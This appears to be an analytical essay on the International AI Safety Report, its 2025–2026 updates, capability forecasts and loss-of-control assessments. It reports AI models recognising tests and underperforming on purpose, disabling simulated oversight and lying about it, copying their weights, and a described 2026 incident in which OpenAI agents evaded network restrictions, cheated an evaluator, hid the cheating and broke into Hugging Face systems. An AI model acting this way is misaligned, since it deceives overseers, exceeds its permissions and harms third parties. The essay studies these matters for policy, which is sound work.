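Safety engineering is also missing, even though John McDermid, a specialist in it, was a senior adviser. Safety engineers could examine how a company would respond to an alert that an AI agent has tried to copy itself to an outside server. Whether the company keeps control may depend on whether anyone reads the alert, whether that person has the authority to shut down a profitable product, and whether staff have learned to ignore such warnings after earlier false alarms.

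Assessing the intentional version of active loss of control requires yet another kind of expertise. Computer scientists can estimate what a person could do with a system that ignores all later commands, but they have no special knowledge of how many people would want to release one. Researchers who study terrorism, extremist movements and insider sabotage are better placed to estimate that number, but the chapter cites none of them.

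## October 2025 to February 2026: faster updates and the first forecasts

By the autumn of 2025 the first report was nine months old, and much of its chapter on AI capabilities was out of date. Bengio had added a note about o3 just before publication, but he couldn't do that for every new model, so his team began publishing shorter reports between the full editions. The second full report also included forecasts for the first time, and by late 2026 its projection for software tasks looked much too slow.

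### The two Key Updates

*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), published the same day as the first Key Update, explained the move to faster updates. In January 2025, reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were new and nobody knew how much they would matter. By October, millions of people used them every day. On FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that take experts hours or days, the best score had risen from about 10% to about 25% since the start of the year. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl also worried that people get used to each advance so quickly that they lose track of how fast AI is improving.

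The *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) described the new capabilities and their implications for biological weapons, cyberattacks, jobs and the oversight of AI. It reported limits alongside most advances. For example, AI systems could solve olympiad problems at gold-medal level but still did badly on realistic workplace tasks, and widespread use of AI had hardly changed the overall figures for jobs and wages.

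A month later, the *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards and risk management. It found progress in both, but models were still not very secure. Attackers given ten tries could bypass a model's safeguards about half the time. As few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could make it misbehave when given a particular prompt. At least 12 companies had published safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year before.

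Smaller teams wrote these updates than wrote the second report, and the contributor lists name far fewer outside readers:

| | First Key Update | Second Key Update | Second report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, including leads | 18 | 13 | 33 |
| Individual outside commenters | 5 | 3 | about 70 |
| Companies and civil society organisations listed as reviewers | 0 | 0 | 48 |

The writers changed with the subject. Biosecurity specialist Nicole Wheeler and labour-market researchers Sam Manning and Lucia Velasco helped write the first Key Update but not the second. Stephen Casper and Jessica Newman joined for the second. This seems a sensible way to work quickly, since a short report on one subject needs fewer disciplines.

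The lighter review is a bigger loss. The panel still gave technical feedback, and both updates list the same 23 senior advisers, but the one specialist who would notice a mistake was less likely to see it. Leaving companies out of the review of a text about their own safeguards avoids an obvious conflict of interest, but they still have influence because the second Key Update uses attack success rates that the developers themselves reported.

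### A narrower scope

In his foreword to the second report, Bengio announced changes to its scope and to how it dealt with the future. The report now covered only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues kept or added eight chapters on risks: criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, reliability, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy. Bengio argued that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high.

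The report still had chapters that required expertise in economics, psychology and biology, but few that required expertise in copyright or privacy law, auditing AI systems for discrimination, or measuring their energy use. Some of the senior advisers have backgrounds in law, sociology or politics, so the change probably affected who drafted the text more than who commented on it.

The second report also leaves out whole disputes. The interim report had set out both sides of the argument over whether an AI system can ever be fair, but the second report has no chapter for that argument or for the dispute between AI developers and the people whose work they use as training data.

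The oldest of these disputes, dating back to Bletchley, is whether AI's wider effects on society are as urgent as the risks from frontier AI. Bengio's team left those effects to other assessments. Most of the disagreement remaining in the second report is about how fast AI will improve and how much harm it could do. Sceptics such as Kapoor and Narayanan kept their roles, but a minister could still mistake this narrower debate for the full range of expert opinion.

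The team didn't apply its new criterion very strictly. The second report covers fake sexual images of real people, which are a serious harm but don't require the most capable AI to make. Its press release on PR Newswire mentions a study which found that 19 of 20 popular "nudify" apps specialise in undressing women. Under the first report's scheme, a writer could have discussed this harm partly as discrimination, but the second report classifies it as criminal misuse, which calls for different experts and suggests different remedies.

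### Four scenarios for 2030

The other change was the use of scenarios and forecasts. The first report had said that AI might advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, without defining those speeds. For the second, the team worked with the OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which was preparing four scenarios of its own. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) gives the full analysis.

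| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Works as a useful assistant on clearly defined tasks that take hours or days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Does many professional computer tasks that take a month, with people setting the direction | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
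| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and works towards broad goals on its own | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and used foresight methods such as listing the main drivers of change and asking how each might develop. They then made the scenarios more concrete with some arithmetic, using a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The measure rates a task by how long it takes a skilled person.

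In software engineering, the length of the tasks that AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months. The scenarios differ in what happens to that trend. If progress stalls, the length doubles once more and then stops growing. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. If progress continues at the same rate, the doubling time stays at about seven months. If progress accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

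A small change of this kind has a large effect over several years. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it could complete 26-minute tasks with an 80% success rate. From that starting point, with a first doubling time of seven months, the rules give task lengths in mid-2030 of about 52 minutes if progress stalls, 11 or 12 hours if it slows and 135 hours if it continues. In the accelerating case, the doubling times are 7 months, 6.3 months, 5.67 months and so on. Their sum never exceeds 7 ÷ 0.1 = 70 months, so the curve goes to infinity in less than six years. Hobbs and colleagues avoid this by not extrapolating beyond tasks of about a month, where they assume the measure breaks down.

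They acknowledge that the numbers are rough. They call the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and calculate that their most dramatic scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster, but in 2034 if each were only 3% faster.

The OECD paper concludes that current evidence cannot rule out any of the four scenarios, and the experts consulted for it agreed. Those experts were not very independent of Bengio's team. Of the nine external experts thanked in the paper for substantial contributions, six were senior advisers to the second report and a seventh was Bengio. This overlap makes it less surprising that the second report and the OECD reached the same view, and their conclusions shouldn't count as two separate pieces of evidence.

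A forecast gives a probability, or a value and a date, so that people can later check how good it was. Calling all four scenarios plausible is therefore not a forecast. The scenarios range from a standstill to AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental work, so almost nothing that happens by 2030 could prove that statement wrong. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios are not predictions and have no probabilities attached.

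Scenarios are still useful for testing plans. A government can ask whether a retraining programme would help workers in all four futures, and drop the programme if it would help only when progress stalls. But if the programme works well in two futures and badly in the other two, the government needs some idea of how likely each future is.

The Forecasting Research Institute had collected such estimates by asking its own panel of experts about three similar futures for 2030. On average, they gave a 28% chance to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress, leaving about half for something in between. Bengio and colleagues used other results from that panel in the same chapter but did not print these figures beside the OECD's scenarios. They wrote only that there was little expert consensus about which path was most likely. That is true, but the panel's figures would also have shown readers how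 likely these experts, on average, considered each extreme.

### The forecast about mathematics

The figures that the second report did print about mathematics come from the same panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who answer a survey about once a month. The researchers recruited highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists, and weighted the four groups equally. They pay experts up to $2,000 a year and offer prizes for accuracy. Arvind Narayanan, who had argued that probabilities of existential risk are too unreliable for policy, co-wrote the paper. This is consistent with his argument, because most of the panel's questions are about things that can be checked within a few years.

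For FrontierMath, the researchers asked experts to forecast the "highest percentage accuracy achieved by an AI model" by 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. The best score when the researchers wrote the question was 19%. For each date, every expert gave a score they thought the real result was equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and the researchers took the median. Bengio and colleagues reported the results as a 50% chance that AI would reach 55% by 2027, and the same chance that it would reach 75% by 2030.

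The second report's summary calls the problems "undergraduate-level", which fits only the easiest quarter of the set. Half the problems need a serious graduate background, and the last quarter need a specialist in the relevant branch of mathematics. The experts were therefore predicting results on a considerably harder set of problems than a reader of the report would think.

By giving a single median, the summary also hides disagreement among the experts, as the phrase "some experts" did in the first report. The median expert thought the 2030 score was as likely to be above 75% as below it, but 23% of the panel put that midpoint at 90% or higher. On another question, the most optimistic quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to earn most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected less than 10%. Across the questions where Murphy and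 colleagues could measure it, about half of the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts.

Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists, and few of the differences were statistically significant. Experts apparently disagree about how fast AI will progress more within fields than between them. Adding economists to a panel can improve its account of what AI will do to wages, but it probably won't change the panel's view of AI's pace very much, so a chair who wants to broaden that view needs people who disagree about pace, whatever their field.

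### Six years of progress in two

The second report also used a much smaller study on whether AI could speed up AI research. METR (2025) ran it with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking 8 people with experience forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow by at least as much as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

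Effective compute combines computing power with better methods. Suppose a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and new methods halve the computing power needed for any given performance. Effective compute has then grown fourfold. The question was therefore whether overall progress would become three times as fast, through more chips, better ideas or both.

| | Median probability | If AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects |
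|---|---|---|
| AI forecasting experts | 20% | 20.5% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 18% |

Bengio and colleagues wrote that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%" under this condition, but this describes only the superforecasters. The experts hardly changed their estimates, perhaps because they already expected AI to pass such a test or thought passing it would make little difference.

The study's most useful result is in the table. The two groups began 12 percentage points apart, and one hypothetical test result brought them within 2.5 points of each other. This is a good way to report a disagreement because it identifies evidence that could end it. The first report's lists of missing evidence had a similar purpose, but they couldn't show how much that evidence would change anyone's view.

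METR's study also found a disagreement that no such test would settle. Participants estimated the probability of four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID and unprecedented changes in the world's energy consumption. The median superforecaster put each below 0.5%, while the median expert put each above 18%. Both groups gave higher figures when they imagined that AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold, but the gap remained. The second report's passage on the study omits this disagreement. A minister would have learned more from it than from the 20% and 8% figures, because the two groups disagreed much more about whether faster research would be dangerous than about whether research would speed up.

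These numbers deserve little weight. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and METR itself warned that the group did not represent AI experts in general. Participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, so replacing one or two people could have changed a median substantially. Bengio and colleagues called it a pilot study but did not mention that it had 18 participants.

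### The task-length trend

The second report's most concrete projection was not an expert's forecast at all. It extended METR's trend. AI could complete software tasks that take people about 30 minutes with an 80% success rate, and that length had been doubling roughly every seven months. If the trend continues for *t* months, the length in minutes is 30 × 2^(*t*/7):

| Months | Task length at 80% success |
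|---|---|
| 0 | 30 minutes |
| 7 | 1 hour |
| 14 | 2 hours |
| 21 | 4 hours |
| 28 | 8 hours |

If we count from publication in February 2026, AI would be able to complete a full working day's task in June 2028. This agrees with the second report's estimate that AI could complete hours-long projects by 2027 or 2028.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour time horizon means AI succeeds at a given rate on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that the AI works for two hours. The person is new to the project, as a freelancer might be, and an employee who knows it would usually be quicker. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic marking, so they are tidier than most real work.

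GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 26 minutes at 80%. (Hobbs and colleagues give the longer figure as 217 minutes in their text and 137 in a table. The table is right, and somebody probably misread "2 hours 17".) The first Key Update used the 50% rate and reported that AI had reached more than two hours, while the second report used the 80% rate and gave half an hour. A reader who compared the two without noticing the rates would think that AI had become worse.

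### Results by late 2026

The trend soon proved too slow. In early May 2026, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes with an 80% success rate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The second report's formula gives about 40 minutes for that month and doesn't reach three hours until August 2027.

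All four OECD scenarios were also too slow. Their rules give 52 to 65 minutes for nine months after GPT-5, a narrow range because the paths had barely begun to separate. METR's result was about three times the highest of these. METR (2026) had warned in March that its estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, because it has only about 230 tasks and none takes longer than 30 hours. But even half the measured figure would be well above all four paths.

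The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was answering questions about the same measure when the result came out. The median expert expected the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. AI had nearly reached both figures with more than seven months to go. The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. The experts were expecting a marked slowdown, since even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, AI would go from three hours to eight in less than ten months.

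METR's next measurements appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, four doublings take a little over 14 months instead of 28.

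The working-week figure cannot go straight into the table above, because it may be for 50% success, as METR's best-known figures are. If it is, 40 hours would correspond to roughly seven and a half hours at 80% success, since GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.3 times its 80% horizon. That is close to the eight hours that the second report's trend gives for June 2028. This is only an estimate, because the ratio may be different for newer models, but the trend would have to be wrong by a lot for the projection to look right again.

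The mathematics forecast is harder to check. The panel's question covers Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath and excludes Tier 4, a later and harder set of problems that can take experts weeks or months, so Tier 4 scores cannot be used to check the forecast. The forecast's next two dates, 1 January 2028 and 1 January 2031, are still to come.

| Forecast | Middle answer | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
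| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 55% by the end of 2027, 75% by the end of 2030 | Not due until January 2028 and January 2031 |
| Longest task at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May; roughly 7.5 hours by November if the conversion holds |
| Eight-hour tasks at 80% success | 2030 (experts), 2028 (superforecasters) | Close, by the same estimate |
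| Six years of progress in two, before 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | Open |

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions some early evidence on the last question, a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. The forecast requires a tripling sustained for two years, so a doubling at one company would not be enough. But it is much closer than most of the superforecasters seem to have expected.

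### Which scenario fits so far

For software tasks, the evidence already rules out a stall that began after 2025. It also makes the "slows" scenario hard to defend, since AI is already close to the task length projected for mid-2030 in that scenario. The speed of recent doublings in task length best fits the "accelerates" scenario.

METR's November tests included tasks that need judgement and have no answer that a computer can check, and models did badly on two of them. In one, they had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In the other, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised. An AI system that can finish a week of well-defined programming but needs people to decide what is worth doing seems closer to the OECD's "continues" scenario. The scenarios also cover robots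 and social skills, and the length of the software tasks that models can complete is very weak evidence about either.

"Continues" is probably the best overall description for now, although software is progressing faster than that. The second report was right that nobody knew how far gains in mathematics and programming would carry over to fields where results are harder to check.

The speed of the trend also needs careful interpretation, because task length is an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The second report's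 projection began at 30 minutes, where difficulty starts to rise steadily. That was a good reason to expect slower growth, but growth sped up.

### What an early miss proves

A median forecast should be too low half the time, so a longer result does not by itself show that an expert who named 3.4 hours as the even-odds task length made a mistake. The size of the miss and the outer parts of the forecast are more informative. If results land above an expert's 75th percentile much more often than one time in four, the expert is overconfident or too pessimistic about progress.

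*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) documents one example. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be above 40. By early March, METR had measured a model at about 12 hours, and she already thought her forecast was much too conservative. But the uncertainty range for that measurement was 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was hard to say how wrong she was. If November's working week is a 50% figure, it is within the range she thought likely, but near the upper end.

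Several misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of bias than one, but only if the questions are independent. Suppose a forecaster gives well-judged medians for ten unrelated questions. The chance that all ten results come out higher is 1 in 1,024. If all ten depend on a single thing, such as how well one new training method works, the chance could be as high as 1 in 2. The second report's trend, the OECD's paths, the panel's answers and Cotra's forecast all concern METR's task lengths, so the misses of 2026 may all reflect the same mistake.

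The missed forecasts show which way these experts have tended to err on software tasks, and the panel had already begun to raise its estimates of AI's effects. When the panel was asked a second time about AI's impact on society by 2040, nine months after the first, both experts and superforecasters gave higher estimates on average. The second report, published in February 2026, could not include these newer estimates because it used answers from the summer of 2025. A Key Update would be a natural place to publish them.

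The experts' error about software doesn't show that their other forecasts are wrong in the same way. Experts who underestimated progress in software may be about right on self-driving cars, where the second report says they expect only limited use by 2030, or may overestimate progress on work that needs judgement. Forecasts about catastrophe have not yet been tested. No extreme event has happened so far, which is consistent with the forecasts of both the superforecasters who gave such events a probability of less than half a per cent and the experts who gave them more than 18%.

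## Loss of control in 2026: the second report, a real incident and the UN panel

In October 2025, Bengio and his team reported in the first Key Update that some AI models can tell when researchers are testing them. In a small number of studies, models had identified a test and then gave answers that misled the researchers about the models' abilities or the objectives they had learned in training. The team warned that this could make AI harder to oversee, but added that most of the evidence came from laboratories and that what it meant for everyday use was very uncertain.

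Four months later, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the second report that models now regularly recognised tests. They quoted reasoning that OpenAI's o3 model wrote out during two tests, and in one, it raised the possibility of failing on purpose "to get deployed". In other experiments, models scored lower than usual when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. New methods reduced such behaviour without eliminating it, and penalising it sometimes produced models whose outputs evaded monitoring.

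A hypothetical example shows why this matters for oversight. Suppose 10 of every 100 models have a dangerous tendency, and a test catches 9 of them with no false alarms. Of the 91 models that pass, 1 is dangerous, or about 1%. Now suppose 6 of those 9 recognise the test and behave well until it is over. The test catches only 3, so 7 of the 97 models that pass are dangerous, or about 7%. A developer that looks only at the test results cannot tell which situation it is in.

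### A third factor

The first report had asked whether AI systems will be able to undermine human control and whether they would do so. In the second report, Bengio and colleagues added the deployment environment, meaning where people use a system and what they allow it to do. They described three aspects of it:

- **Criticality:** how important the things are that the system works with, such as a power grid or a bank's payments.
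- **Access:** what the system can reach, such as the internet or rented computers.
- **Permissions:** what people have authorised it to do, such as run code or open accounts.

A customer service chatbot has few opportunities to copy itself, however capable it is, but an AI agent with a cloud computing account has many more.

This is an improvement for ministers because a government department can already decide which of its systems an AI agent may enter, whereas nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model has the right goals. The new factor also allows for the institutional questions that the first report mostly left out, but the second report does not develop them very far. It states that economic incentives and strategic pressures shape deployment decisions, and cites the first report as its source.

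The overall risk is roughly the product of the three factors. Suppose an expert sees a 60% chance that AI systems will gain the necessary capabilities, a 10% chance that such systems would then use them against their overseers, and a 50% chance that one of them would be somewhere it could succeed. The overall risk is 0.60 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 3%. If strict limits on access cut the last figure to 10%, the risk falls to 0.6%.

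But the factors are not independent. Bengio and colleagues include access that a system "can gain" for itself. If a capable system could get around the new limits in half of the cases they were meant to block, the last figure would be 30% instead of 10%, and the overall risk would be 1.8%, three times what it would be if the limits held. Limits on access therefore help most while systems are still too weak to get past them.

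Other parts of the chapter shrank. The first report listed ten relevant capabilities, and the second listed seven, which the writers called a selection. The table no longer includes offensive cyber capabilities, which the text still mentions, or the ability to develop AI. The mathematical arguments about power-seeking are also gone. The description of Wen and colleagues' experiment on persuasive wrong answers no longer involves summaries, which appears to be a correction.

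### From three groups of experts to two

The first report described three groups of experts. One found loss of control implausible, one found it likely, and one saw a "modest-likelihood" risk that deserved attention because the harm could be so severe. The second report describes only two groups. Some experts still find loss of control implausible, while others think it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention because of its potential severity.

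Someone who read the first report would learn that at least some experts expect humanity to lose control of AI, while someone who read the second would probably conclude that the worried experts see a small chance of a terrible outcome. For a disaster as bad as extinction, a probability of 1% might well be "sufficiently likely" to merit attention, but the phrase also covers an expert's estimate of 70%.

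The 2026 report does not explain the change. It may have merged the experts who think loss of control is likely with those who think it merits attention, since anyone in the first group also belongs in the second. If so, the new sentence is accurate, but it hides the most alarmed experts in a group that sounds moderate, which is strange for a report that is supposed to describe disagreement.

The second report presented the sceptics' view more fully than the first. Bengio and colleagues cited four works for it and gave two reasons behind it: AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Readers can check both reasons against later events. The report cited six works for the opposing view that outcomes as bad as extinction are plausible.

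The report still gives no probability of loss of control, although it contains forecasts about mathematics and the speed of AI research. Its chapter on loss of control lists the lack of "uncertainty estimation" about future capabilities and tendencies among the evidence gaps. The report states only that expert opinion "varies greatly", and does not use the estimates of extreme events in METR's small study.

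### Passive loss of control moves to another chapter

In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues explained that the second report's chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind. They wrote that a new chapter on human autonomy "partly discussed" scenarios similar to the passive kind, in which people stop overseeing AI.

That chapter includes some of the evidence that the first report lacked. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. In a clinical study, after several months of using AI to help find tumours, doctors became about 6% worse at finding them without it. A hospital could use both results when deciding how staff should check an AI system's work.

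However, these studies are about individuals, while passive loss of control is mainly a worry about institutions, such as a ministry that can no longer explain its own benefit decisions, or competing firms that all hand their trading to AI because their rivals have. Psychologists can explain why one official stops checking, but it would take political scientists and economists to explain why nobody replaces that official. The report divides the subject between two chapters, and neither properly covers this institutional part.

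### The judgements of February 2026

Bengio and colleagues stated firmly that current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks" and that long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible", because AI agents reliably failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles.

Models had shown worrying behaviour in laboratory tests. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. One model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. But models could not reliably complete important steps in copying themselves in the real world, such as passing cloud computing companies' identity checks.

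The report found a general pattern in this evidence. Models showed rudimentary forms of the relevant capabilities in particular experiments, but usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Loss of control would require a system to combine several capabilities in sequence, over a long time and outside the laboratory. The report judged this to be beyond the systems of the time, but warned that the capabilities were improving.

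### The breach at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that it had detected and contained an autonomous AI agent inside its systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that its own agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. Both companies had been among the industry reviewers of the second report.

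OpenAI had been training and testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks. The fullest short account of what they did is on a UN body's page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Between May and July, the agents bypassed network restrictions and communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating, and they compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps.

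Scientific American reported that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face had found no evidence of changes to its public models, but it was still investigating whether the breach had affected partner or customer data.

OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the episode mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies" to solve hard tasks. It calls this the most severe activity of its kind that it has identified from its models, and attributes it mainly to a highly capable research model that it used only internally.

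### What the incident changes

The incident is hardest to reconcile with the judgement by Bengio and colleagues in February that the combination of capabilities needed for loss of control was beyond current systems. That summer, the agents got past restrictions, concealed some of their behaviour and broke into another company's systems, all without step-by-step human direction. They fell well short of the full combination, but they had much more of it than the laboratory studies had shown, and they used it on real systems.

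The incident is weaker evidence against the statement about long-term operation. The agents were active from May to July, but in separate runs, so this does not show that any single agent worked towards a goal for weeks. METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, which reached about a working week by November, are a better reason to think that the statement is out of date.

The judgement that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control still holds, at least under the writers' definition, which required that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Hugging Face contained the intruder. The writers were also describing systems from before December 2025, when they stopped collecting evidence. But one of their reasons has weakened. They wrote in the executive summary that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, and by the summer OpenAI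 had an internal model with considerably more of them.

Any assessment of published research can miss a model like that one. Bengio's team can review what developers and outside testers report about a model, but a company may use a stronger one for months before anyone outside knows what it can do. A minister who read in February that current systems posed no immediate risk would naturally have assumed that this covered the companies' internal systems too.

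The incident makes it harder for sceptics to argue that AI will never develop the capabilities, although breaking into a company is still very far from escaping human control for good. Their other argument, about monitoring, has some support, since Hugging Face detected and contained the agent. But the company raised the alarm publicly before OpenAI confirmed its responsibility, which is not how a developer's own monitoring should work.

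A single success is also weak evidence of how reliable such defences are. Defences that stopped only half of intrusions would still have a 50% chance of stopping any one of them. Even defences that stopped 95% would have only about a 36% chance of stopping twenty in a row (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). Most failures would probably do limited damage, as this one did, so these figures measure how reliable containment is, not how likely a catastrophe is.

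The incident is also limited evidence of what AI systems tend to do. OpenAI was training and testing these agents on cybersecurity, so methods of breaking into computers were part of their work. An agent that takes forbidden shortcuts in such a test is a serious problem for OpenAI, but it is much less clear how often an agent that books travel or processes invoices would do anything similar.

### The UN panel

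The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and later appointed its 40 members. Bengio chairs it jointly with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, announced the members' confirmation in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, according to AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). He asked for less hype and less fear about AI, but he also said the panel aimed to make human control "a technical reality", an unusual goal for a body that only assesses evidence.

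The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, while OpenAI's agents were still active and two weeks before the public knew about them. Ressa said at the launch that the members had written it in about a month and a half, according to a United Nations transcript. Bengio's team had spent about six months on the interim report.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | The Chair | The General Assembly |
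| Who settles the text | The writing group, led by the Chair | The 40 members, by broad consensus |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | No approval of the findings |
| Subject in 2026 | Emerging risks from general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
| Shorter publications | Key Updates | Thematic briefs |

The UN panel gives people from more fields a direct say in the text. Ressa listed physicists, doctors, economists, computer scientists and a philosopher among its members. In the International AI Safety Report, most experts outside computer science can only comment. But the UN panel does not include the best-known opponents in the debate over catastrophic risk, Hinton, Russell, Narayanan and Kapoor, who all worked on the second report. Panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are also senior advisers to the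 second report.

The UN panel's members serve in a personal capacity, which partly solves the problem of the missing American nominee. Two of them, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are American and can sign a finding without committing their government to it, though their government also has less reason to feel bound by what they sign.

### How the preliminary report describes the risk

Ressa told reporters that a group of 40 scientists who have to agree moves towards the centre, so the report contained "the minimum we all agree on". Even so, its language on loss of control was stronger than what Bengio's team had used in February. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control of AI agents grows significantly as people give them more freedom to act, and that existing oversight cannot adequately manage this risk.

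Newer evidence may explain part of the difference, since the panel used data up to May 2026. For example, it reported that the best score on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, had reached 88%. That score was already higher than the second report's median forecasts for both 2027 and 2030.

But the panel also used older evidence. To show that AI can do AI research, the panel cited what appears to be the same contest between AI agents and human experts that the first report described in January 2025. The panel warned that the result was a minimum for what AI could do, because AI had improved since then.

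I think length and format matter more here than the new data.

The panel gave loss of control one paragraph in a report of fewer than 60 pages, while Bengio's team had a chapter, with room for caveats. The panel's paragraph mentions no expert who finds the danger implausible, although the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus.

The panel also borrowed the evidence dilemma and changed it. In the second report, the dilemma includes the risk that governments acting early may entrench measures that don't work. In the summary of the preliminary report, the panel wrote that policymakers need evidence and that it may arrive too late to use, but left out the risk of acting too early. What remains is mostly an argument for hurrying. Elsewhere the panel wrote that AI agents are a change that "demands action", which is close to the kind of advice it is not supposed to give.

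At the launch, Bengio defended the ban on recommendations, saying that mixing truth with preferences distorts the truth. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as a partial example. The UN panel supplies evidence, and governments discuss what to do about it in a separate body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

### The brief on the incident

The panel published an advance unedited version of its brief on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's confirmation. The brief drew on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. In the press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". These are the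 three factors from the second report.

The panel separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control or give a probability or date for one. It also refused to treat this uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control, and pointed out that stopping these agents does not show that anyone could stop more capable ones.

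This reasoning is sound and clearer than the second report's description of two groups of experts. A minister learns that the incident proves neither safety nor disaster, but doesn't learn whether the panel's members think a severe loss of control is a remote possibility or a serious prospect. The panel could easily have collected private estimates from its forty members.

The press release is less restrained than this approach suggests. The panel wrote in it that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", which is a large conclusion to draw from one contained breach, even with the wider research behind it. It also used a broader definition of loss of control than Bengio's team had:

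| Source | What counts as loss of control | Does the incident qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| First report | AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it | No, because Hugging Face contained the agent |
| Second report's chapter | The same, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain | No, judging by the disclosed damage |
| UN brief | Humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system | Arguably, until the companies stopped it |

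The second report's executive summary keeps the older wording about having no clear path to regaining control, so Bengio has now overseen at least three definitions in two years. Using different definitions, two experts who agree on every fact about the summer could still disagree about whether humans had lost control of an AI system.

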